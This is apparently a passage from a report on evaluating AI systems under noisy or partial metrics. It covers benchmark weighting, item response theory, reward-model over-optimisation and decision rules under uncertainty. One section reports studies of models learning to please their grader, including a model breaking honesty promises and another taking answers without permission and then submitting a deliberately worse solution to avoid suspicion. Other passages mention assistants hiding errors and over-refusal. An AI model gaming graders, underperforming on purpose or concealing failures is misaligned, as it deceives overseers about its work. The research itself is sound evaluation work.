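Removing the shared error improves comparisons when that error carries no information about which proxy is better, or when the company has enough data to measure the smaller gaps that remain. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the reliability of the measured effects on the reference measure, which was only about 0.10 in Provenzano's archive. At that level, none of the methods that fully removed the shared error overtook the uncorrected method, even with 1,000 experiments. At a reliability of 0.60, the method that scored 0.730 in the table came out ahead with 262 experiments, and at 0.95 it needed only 50.

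For a typical candidate, the 262 experiments were equivalent to only about ten equally influential ones, because a few had much larger measured effects than the others and dominated the results.

Provenzano checked the result on real data by ranking the candidates on half of the experiments and scoring them on the other half. The uncorrected ranking had an average correlation of 0.25 with the later results, compared with 0.12 for the method at the bottom of the table. No single difference between methods was statistically significant, but the methods came out in nearly the same order as the simulation predicted.

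These results all come from one company and could reverse at another. An AI developer that measures a proxy and an expert review on the same tasks can run Provenzano's split-half check on its own archive. With only a dozen past changes to a system, the check will be too noisy to settle much, but any elaborate correction will be too noisy as well.

### Equal weights

If the data are too limited to estimate good weights, an evaluator can weight every component equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this approach in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a weighted sum improper if its weights were not chosen to best fit the data. The evaluator divides each component by its standard deviation to put them all on a common scale, reverses signs where needed so that higher values always point in the same direction, and adds the components up.

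In one study, researchers predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from 10 measurements. The equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.60 with actual grades, compared with 0.57 for regression weights tested on students not used to fit them and an average of 0.33 for human judges. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, equal weights did worse than regression (0.34 versus 0.46) because the sample was large enough to estimate the weights well. Dawes suggests that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per component to outperform equal weights. For a composite of five components, that means expert reviews of at least 75 to 100 AI systems.

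*The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) explains the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased but do not vary from sample to sample, because nobody estimates them from the data. The paper also describes a dispute from the 1970s in which Wainer claimed that equal weights help in almost any circumstances, while Pruzek and Frederick thought they help only in very limited ones.

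Much depends on how the components are related. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so doubling one weight or the other makes little difference. In general, if the correlation between X and Y is r, the correlation between the composites is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

It rises to 0.93 when r is 0.5, falls to 0.50 when r is −0.5, and reaches zero when r is −0.8. Dawes says the result generally holds as long as the components are not negatively correlated. When they are, equal weights can fail. They produce a tie between A and B because, with only two assistants, scaling makes the gap in visible failures exactly as large as the gap in hidden ones.

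As in the stock-ordering study, the winner is less certain than the overall order. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a leaderboard that combines six benchmarks. The winner changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Dropping MMLU-Pro, which largely duplicated another benchmark, barely changed the overall order but moved the leader to fourth place.

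Weighting scores by their precision can have a similar effect. *AI Cartography* (2026) re-ranked a leaderboard after giving noisier scores less weight. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. The top places are therefore sensitive to how noise is treated, but there was no reference measure to show which ranking is better.

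### Removing faulty test items

Evaluators face the same choice within a single benchmark, where each item (a question or task) is a small noisy component. Some items are broken, and it seems obvious that evaluators should remove them.

How removing a broken item affects a comparison depends on how the item is broken. If every system fails it, removing it raises all scores and leaves the order unchanged. If it passes or fails work at random, removing it reduces noise. If its tests are too lenient, keeping it hides failures and gives an unfair advantage to a system that often leaves work unfinished.

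In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. An evaluator who relied on the agents' review would therefore keep more of the tasks that hide failures.

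The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% are sound, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The faults therefore did not simply lower every score. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark and did not try to fix it by removing the broken tasks.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated scores without the faulty tasks on five benchmarks for AI agents. The average score rose on all five, and even removing only the tasks with major faults changed scores enough to affect rankings. The rise suggests that correct work was being marked wrong on many flagged tasks, but it could also mean that auditors are more likely to find fault with hard tasks.

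Items can also have subtler faults. In TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the wording of an answer can reveal whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removed the most affected questions, cutting the benchmark from 790 questions to 476. Across 14 models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with the old one. Rankings from random sets of 476 questions had an average correlation of 0.961 with the old one, and 8% of these sets changed the ranking more than the targeted removal did. So most of the change could have come from having fewer questions.

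### Keeping only the most informative items

Some evaluators shorten a benchmark by keeping the items that best separate strong models from weak ones, but these items are not always the most dependable. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings, which varied the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and how the model's answer was read. An item was fragile for a model if the model got it right under some settings and wrong under others.

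The items that best separated the models were fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for all items. On the full benchmark, four models came first under at least one setting. That number rose to an average of 5.1 with 100 random items and 5.7 with the 100 items that best separated the models.

Removing the fragile items would not have produced a better ranking, because few of the remaining items would have separated neighbouring models. On the items that both models in a neighbouring pair answered consistently, five of the 11 pairs gave identical answers and four more differed on only one item. Parupudi concludes that the order of neighbouring models depends on the settings. But an item counts as fragile if its result differs under just one of the 26 settings, and two of those settings used a very different scoring method. Four models came first under at least one setting,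 but two of them did so under only one setting each, by one item and three items. The other two won under the remaining 24, usually by a wide margin.

Removing items can also change how difficult a benchmark is. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out that a benchmark with mostly easy questions gives easy questions most of the weight, even though every item counts equally. They put difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far, on average, the questions would have to move along it to match the mix the evaluator wants. If the difference between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the benchmark's error in that difference is at most

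L × average distance.

If L is 0.5 and the average distance is 0.1, the error is at most 5 percentage points, so the benchmark can't reverse a true lead larger than that. Ten of the 25 benchmarks in the study were at least 0.1 away from an even spread of difficulty. But an even spread is only a default, and an evaluator who knows how hard the tasks are in actual use should compare the benchmark's spread of difficulty with theirs instead.

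### Item response theory

Item response theory, which educational testers use to score exams, gives items different weights instead of keeping some and removing others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. In their version, the chance that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The information that an item gives about a model's ability is

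a² × P × (1 − P).

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. An item with the same discrimination that the model passes 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information. When the chance of passing is even, doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information.

Once the evaluator knows each item's difficulty and discrimination, the estimate of ability depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the items passed. An item that barely separates strong models from weak ones therefore gets a weight near zero, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a cut-off for dropping items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that about ten items chosen to suit each model were enough to recover the full score on several of its benchmarks, and that this kind of adaptive testing also works on benchmarks that mix different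 kinds of harm.

The weights are also noisy estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, found the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and checked them on the other. On AdvBench, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. When the researchers shrank the estimates towards typical values, the figure rose to 68%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it rose from 38% to 76%.

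A larger problem for hidden failures is that the method weights items by how well they agree with the rest of the test, regardless of how much harm the failures would cause. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single ability explained only 47% of the variation in the models' safety results, and that they needed three to explain 77%. As Desai and colleagues also found, models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too. If an evaluator measured both kinds of refusal on one scale, the method could treat overcaution, which is a real problem, as noise or even as a sign of safety.

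The same could happen with the assistants. Suppose a long test contains many items for visible failures and a few for hidden ones, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated across systems. The items for hidden failures would get almost no weight, even though each hidden failure does ten times as much harm. To avoid this, the evaluator can estimate visible and hidden failures on separate scales, then combine the estimates, weighting each by the harm that kind of failure does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models gave the same result because these can't help rank the models, but an evaluator measuring how often a rare failure occurs still needs to count them.

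## What happens when the metric is used to select or train systems

Besides comparing finished assistants, which does not change them, developers use metrics to choose among many versions of a system and to train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Selection and training both favour anything that improves the score, including luck in the test and changes that raise the score while making something the metric leaves out worse.

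### Why the winner's score is too good

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of an assistant. Their true harm averages 300 units per 1,000 tasks, with a standard deviation of 30, and the test adds unbiased noise with the same standard deviation. If true harm and noise are both normally distributed, the version with the least measured harm will score about 194, which is 106 units better than average. But the reliability of the scores is 0.5, so only about half of that difference is real, and the selected version's true harm is about 247.

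Each score is unbiased, but the winner's score is biased because the developer chose it for being low. The bias grows with the number of versions, and the winner's score is too low by about 33 units with 10 versions, 53 with 100 and 69 with 1,000. The developer can correct for this by shrinking the winner's score towards the average, or can test the winner again on new tasks, since the noise in the second test didn't influence the choice.

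Selection does more damage when some versions have noisier scores than others. Suppose the developer tests 50 of the versions as before and the other 50 so briefly that the noise has a standard deviation of 90. The lowest score will almost always come from the briefly tested group. It will be about 87, but that version's true harm will be about 279. The lowest score in the other group will be about 205, with a true harm of about 252. Shrinking each score according to its noise before choosing will usually lead the developer to the better version.

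### Choosing on a partial metric

Testing the winner again does not help if the metric omits a failure. Suppose the developer now counts visible failures exactly and picks the version with the fewest. Visible harm has a standard deviation of 30 across the 100 versions, and hidden harm has a standard deviation of 60. The effect on total harm depends on how the two are correlated:

| Correlation between visible and hidden harm | Visible harm of the winner, compared with average | Hidden harm | Total harm |
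|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −75 | −45 | −120 |
| 0 | −75 | 0 | −75 |
| −0.3 | −75 | +45 | −30 |
| −0.7 | −75 | +105 | +30 |

Below a correlation of −0.5, the developer would do better to pick a version at random. This is also where the slope of true harm on the visible count becomes negative.

A negative correlation is plausible because some changes turn visible failures into hidden ones. If assistant A carried on after errors instead of reporting them, 20 of its 200 visible failures might become hidden. The visible count would fall from 200 to 180, but the total harm would rise from 250 to 430. A developer who tries many changes and keeps those that lower the visible count will keep this one. Developers can also leave a failure unmeasured without meaning to. OpenAI's pre-release tests of the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, did not track flattery.

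In this example, stronger selection on the visible count either steadily reduces or steadily increases total harm. In practice, optimising a metric often helps at first and does harm later. One explanation is that early improvements don't take resources that something else needs, but later ones do.

### Pushing a partial metric to its maximum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a system fully maximises a metric that covers only some of the features people care about. Their model assumes that:

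- more of any feature increases true value, if the others stay the same;
- resources are limited, and more of any feature uses more of them;
- each feature has a lowest possible value;
- the metric increases with every feature it includes and ignores the rest;
- true value, the metric and the use of resources all change continuously, without jumps.

They prove that if the system settles at the metric's maximum, every feature the metric ignores is at its minimum. If an ignored feature were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly without affecting the metric, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the metric includes. This would raise the metric, so it could not have been at its maximum.

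Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation service. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If no value can fall below zero, the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true value rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two features the metric included.

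A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising the metric must be harmful. It requires compactness, which roughly means that one feature cannot be traded for another without limit while true value stays above a fixed level. Under this condition, optimisation eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided an ignored feature can fall far enough.

### When optimisation leaves people worse off

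Neth objects that the ignored feature may not be able to fall that far. In a simple example, people care about two features, x and y. True value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. A system that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss only if the starting state had a higher true value. The table assumes that the system keeps y unchanged for as long as resources allow.

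| Starting values of x and y | True value at the start | Highest true value along the way | True value when x reaches its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

In both cases, true value rises and then falls. But people who started at 2 and 2 still end up slightly better off, even though the example meets the compactness condition.

Neth also argues that compactness excludes too much, because it can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Squeezing x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 would break the condition, although maximising x would still lead to the same poor outcome. Neth therefore proposes two other conditions:

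- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximising the metric then never gives the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the metric then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

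Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example, but Actual Balance holds only from 3 and 3. For hidden failures, Actual Balance holds if an assistant that took no care to avoid them would be worse than today's, however few visible failures it had. This is probably true of an assistant that can delete files.

In this example, maximising x alone achieves 4.25 units of true value, while the best state achieves 6.64. Measuring y as well and maximising the sum would therefore be worthwhile if measuring y uses up no more than the difference of 2.39 units.

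These results describe where the process ends but not how quickly it gets there. One response is to stop optimising once true value starts to fall. Neth considers this more realistic than constantly redesigning the metric, which would require measuring the features that were too hard to measure originally. But stopping in time requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, which may become clear only months later when failures are hidden.

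A metric that includes every feature can also fail if it misjudges a single outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that controls two railway switches. The system assigns three of the four settings the same values people do, but it assigns the highest value to the setting that makes two trains collide, so it will cause the collision if it always chooses the setting with the highest value.

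Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, one wrongly valued outcome is enough to make such a catastrophe possible, however many outcomes there are. They do not show that training is likely to produce the particular error that would cause one. They suggest limiting optimisation, for example by choosing at random from the best-looking options. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so a system that picked at random from the top tenth, about 102 settings, would choose one wrongly valued setting about 1% of the time.

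### How strongly to reward a noisy measure

Economists study a similar problem when they ask how employers should link pay to performance. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) judges a performance measure by its distortion, which is the mismatch between what it rewards and what the employer values, and by its risk, which comes from noise in the measure.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, set out the mathematics. Let f list how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the employer's value, and let g list how much it adds to the measure. Distortion is the angle θ between these two lists, treated as arrows:

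cos θ = f·g / (|f| |g|).

Here f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. At an angle of zero, the measure rewards each task in proportion to its value. In the running example, preventing a visible failure is worth 1 and preventing a hidden one is worth 10. A count of only visible failures is 84° away from true harm, and a count that weights all failures equally is 39° away.

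If effort becomes steadily more costly to the employee, the best reward per unit of the measure is

f·g / (|g|² + rσ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the employee's risk aversion. A noisy measure makes pay unpredictable, and the employer has to compensate a risk-averse employee for that.

Suppose an employee has two equally valuable tasks. The employer measures the first exactly and the second with noise variance σ². The employer can ignore the second measurement, add both with equal weight, or reward each task separately. The formula for the best reward gives the following net value, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk:

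| rσ² | Second task dropped | Equal weights | Each task with its own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the net value is 2 / (2 + rσ²), so the employer should drop the noisy task once rσ² exceeds 2. With separate weights, the first task gets a weight of 1 and the second gets

1 / (1 + rσ²).

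This weight falls as noise increases but never reaches zero, so the employer should never drop the second task. As with shrinkage, dropping a noisy component makes sense only if it would otherwise get too much weight.

### When tasks compete for effort

The calculation assumes that more effort on one task does not make the other harder. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers tasks that compete for the same time and attention. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

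If the first task has an exact measure and the second has none, their formula for the best reward on the first becomes

value of the first task − (value of the second × effort lost on the second per unit gained on the first).

If each visible failure that an assistant's developers remove adds k hidden failures, the reward for removing a visible failure should be 1 − 10k. If removing 20 visible failures adds one hidden failure, k is 0.05 and the reward should be half of what it would otherwise be. If removing 10 adds one, the reward should be zero. Assistant B has 50 fewer visible failures than A and 10 more hidden ones. If that difference reflects the trade-off B's developers face, k is 0.2 and any reward for reducing the visible count does more harm than good.

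Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where the employer should offer no performance pay. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done without it is worthless. If the builder can move effort freely between the two, even a small bonus for finishing on time will draw all of it away from detail. A fixed fee is better because the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide it sensibly.

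### From employees to trained models

Distortion applies directly to AI training, which changes a model's behaviour in whatever way raises the score. Trade-offs between tasks also occur in training, but they arise because improving one kind of behaviour can make another worse, rather than because working hours are limited. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones.

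The threshold of 2 for rσ² does not carry over, because a model has no income at risk and so no obvious equivalent of r. Bias also matters more than noise here, because training can reward the same mistake thousands of times. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their conclusions do not depend on risk aversion, since an employee who can manipulate the measure creates a similar cost. The manipulation case is closer to the problem in AI training.

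The case for paying the builder a fixed fee applies more loosely to models. The builder does some careful work without a reward, and a model may similarly have useful habits from earlier training that no metric tracks. Gentle optimisation is less likely than strong optimisation to remove these habits.

Developers can also optimize for a metric without training on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores can lead to a later pay rise or a better class. Similarly, a developer who keeps a safety test out of training but releases only versions that pass it is still selecting for whatever helps a model pass.

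### Experiments on over-optimisation

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a chatbot optimises this prediction too far. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked its score from the gold model.

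The researchers optimised for the predicted score in two ways. One was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the predicted score kept rising.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For the best of n answers, it is

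KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

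The reward model's errors must have been larger or more systematic among the answers that optimisation favoured, because random noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a higher predicted score would always mean a higher gold score on average, just as the winner among the 100 versions was still better than average.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from the original.

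Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length, which models can easily exploit, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

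√min(ln M, K).

Once the amount of optimisation, K, exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation brings no gain and may make the model worse. Collecting more comparisons raises this limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, but the achievable gain rises by only about 41% because it grows with the square root of the limit.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They conclude that training on preferences resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random candidates, which is the same problem as choosing among 100 versions of an assistant.

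These experiments probably understate the problem because they all use a model in place of people. If the gold model does not detect a kind of failure, the gold score will not fall when that failure becomes more common.

### Training against a detector

An evaluator who has built a detector for hidden failures may also want to use it in training. This can reduce harm, but it can also make the detector useless for measurement.

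Assistant B has 15 hidden failures per 1,000 tasks, and the detector catches 6 of them. Suppose training removes those 6 and leaves the 9 the detector misses. Hidden harm falls from 150 to 90, a real improvement. But the detector's sensitivity to B's remaining failures is now zero, and the only flags left are about 10 false alarms. An evaluator who still assumes a sensitivity of 40% will get a corrected estimate of about zero hidden failures, when there are 9.

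The developer can still use the detector in training if the evaluator measures its sensitivity again afterwards, or relies instead on expert review or a different kind of detector that was not used in training. An audit of unflagged tasks from before the training would not reveal the change in sensitivity.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend.

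To test whether a model follows the grader or users, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believed each preferred. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader prefers, they are following the grader and not users.

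The two preferences had to conflict because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's preference and models assumed that others shared it. A model that followed the grader's preference might then have been trying to please users. The researchers also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

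They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

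One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task:

| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the reverse | 24% | 9% |

The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made both versions think more about honesty. That could lower the rates in both rows, but it does not explain why the gap between them grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

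Training a model to cheat on tests also made its behaviour more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Changing those beliefs shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version that had learned to exploit its graders.

The o3 results come from one older model before safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in newer models. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its work to match. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

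A reward-seeking model can do well on a safety test without being safe in use, because it behaves well when it believes a grader is checking. Asking it to choose between satisfying its grader and satisfying its users may not reveal the problem either. When given such a choice directly, GPT-5.5 treated the question as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

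## Reaching a decision when a failure mode stays unmeasured

An evaluator may have to choose an assistant without a usable detector for a failure, a tested proxy or time for expert review. The evaluator can then work out how large the failure would have to be to change the choice, and judge whether it could be that large.

### The tipping point

As shown earlier, extra hidden failures outweigh assistant B's 50-unit lead on visible harm if there are more than 5 per 1,000 tasks, at 10 units of harm each. The evaluator can calculate this threshold, called the *tipping point*, without having seen any hidden failures. If people disagree about how much harm a hidden failure does, the evaluator can report a tipping point for each estimate. It is 10 extra failures if each does 5 units of harm, and 2.5 if each does 20.

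B's measured lead is uncertain. With 1,000 tasks per assistant, its standard error is 17 units, so the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 83. If B had just 1.7 more hidden failures than the other assistant, the lower end would fall to zero, and B's overall lead could be due to chance.

Medical statisticians use the same method when patients drop out of a trial. Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, describe it as finding how far the assumptions about these patients must change before the trial's conclusion changes. They add that a distant tipping point does not prove the original assumptions right. According to *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, the method may appeal to researchers who struggle to choose values for the unknown quantity in advance.

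Differences already measured can help evaluators decide whether a tipping point is plausible. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* works through a simulated study based on patient questionnaires. The treatment's benefit vanished if treated patients who did not reply were 7.2 points worse off than the analysis predicted. Known differences between patients who replied and those who did not were equivalent to 4 to 6 points, so a tipping point of 7.2 was at the edge of what seemed plausible.

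The evaluator could look at earlier pairs of assistants for which experts had counted the hidden failures. If the difference within pairs averaged zero with a standard deviation of 10 failures, as in the prior used earlier for shrinkage, B would have more than 5 extra failures about 31% of the time.

### Worst-case bounds

When some outcomes are missing, the economist Charles Manski starts with what the data show without any assumptions about those outcomes. He explains this method in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Suppose experts cannot judge 10% of an assistant's tasks and find that it failed 3% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then between 2.7%, if it failed none of the unclear tasks, and 12.7%, if it failed all of them. Testing more tasks will not narrow this range if a tenth of the new ones are unclear too.

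Suppose the evaluator knows only that each assistant's hidden failure rate is between 0 and 2%, or 0 to 20 failures per 1,000 tasks. The rule of three gives roughly this upper limit when experts review 150 tasks and find no hidden failures.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no hidden failures | 200 | 150 |
| Harm with 20 hidden failures | 400 | 350 |

The cost of A is between 200 and 400, and the cost of B is between 150 and 350. B's cost could therefore be as much as 250 lower than A's or as much as 150 higher, so the data don't show which is better.

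*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran abandoned such bounds for surveys because they were too conservative.

In a trial of an online balance programme for older adults, the worst case was far from the tipping point. *Clinical effectiveness of a digitally delivered balance program for older adults* reports that 56 people dropped out of the programme and 32 out of the comparison group. Among those who finished, people on the programme had 36% fewer falls. When the researchers assigned the worst outcome to everyone who had left the programme, its fall rate became almost three times that of the comparison group. But to erase the benefit, the dropouts would have had to average at least two falls each, 3.3 times the average among those who stayed. The researchers considered this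 implausible, although it would be more plausible if people had left because they kept falling.

### Narrowing the bounds with expert estimates

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Relying on expert estimates adds such an assumption. Suppose experts read 50 of each assistant's runs, find no hidden failures and conclude that neither assistant makes more than 4 per 1,000 tasks. B's cost minus A's then lies between −90 and −10, so B is better at every hidden-failure rate the experts consider possible.

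This is the wrong choice, because the true rates are 5 and 15. Any limit below 5 would have favoured B, so the decision depends entirely on whether the experts were right to rule out the tipping point. Fifty runs were too few to justify ruling it out, since 50 runs of B will contain no hidden failure about 47% of the time.

Combining several experts' estimates can make the problem worse. Manski gives an example in which data from three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. But suppose three reviewers put B's hidden failures at 4–12, 8–20 and 10–30 per 1,000. Their ranges overlap at 10–12, which looks precise but excludes the true value of 15 because the first reviewer was wrong. The full span of their estimates, 4–30, is less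 useful but includes 15.

### Choosing when the ranges overlap

An evaluator who cannot narrow the range enough still has to choose. Manski discusses three ways to do so:

- *Expected welfare*: assign probabilities to the possible rates and choose the assistant with the lower average harm. This favours B unless the evaluator expects it to have more than 5 extra hidden failures on average.
- *Maximin*: choose the assistant whose worst case is least bad. With both hidden rates between 0 and 2%, this is B, at 350 units compared with 400.
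- *Minimax regret*: minimise the most that a wrong choice could cost. Choosing A could cost up to 250 units more than choosing B, while choosing B could cost up to 150 more than choosing A, so this also favours B.

Maximin and minimax regret both favour B here because the range of hidden failures is the same for each assistant, so the choice depends only on the visible failures. Even a rough expert estimate can change that. If experts put A's hidden failures between 0 and 10 per 1,000 and B's between 10 and 20, B's cost could be anywhere from 50 lower to 150 higher than A's. Either assistant could still have the lower cost, but both rules now choose A.

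A company that can use both assistants might split its work between them. To minimise the largest possible regret under the original bounds, it would give B

250 / (250 + 150) = 62.5%

of the tasks. The most it could lose compared with the better assistant would fall from 150 units to about 94.

All these rules cover only the possibilities the evaluator has listed, so none of the ranges includes a failure mode that nobody has thought of.

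### Comparing an omitted factor with a measured one

Researchers using regression face a similar problem when they have not measured a factor that affects their results. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises the resulting bias as the omitted factor's impact times its imbalance. In the running example, the impact is 10 units per hidden failure and the imbalance is B's 10 extra failures, so the bias is 100 units.

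The main example is a survey from Darfur, in western Sudan. People injured in attacks on their villages had attitudes towards peace that were more favourable than those of uninjured people, by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis compared people within the same village and adjusted for sex, age and occupation, but not for whether they lived in the village centre. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain the whole result.

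Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a *robustness value* that covers any omitted factor:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

Here f is the estimate divided by its standard error and by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of people in the study). In the Darfur survey, f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. Omitted factors would have to explain at least 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes to reduce the estimate to zero. If they explained 7.6% of both, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

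Few people can judge whether 13.9% is a lot, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the omitted factor with sex, which they did measure. They argue that sex was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village, because attackers targeted women for sexual violence. An omitted factor as strong as sex would still leave 77% of the estimated effect, and a factor three times as strong would leave 32%.

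An AI evaluator could use this method on records of ordinary use, where employees choose which assistant gets each task. If they give A the harder tasks, B will look better than it is. The evaluator might find that difficulty would need three times the influence of task length to explain B's lead. For hidden failures, the evaluator can simply compare the gap in hidden harm with the gap in visible harm, which in the running example is half as large.

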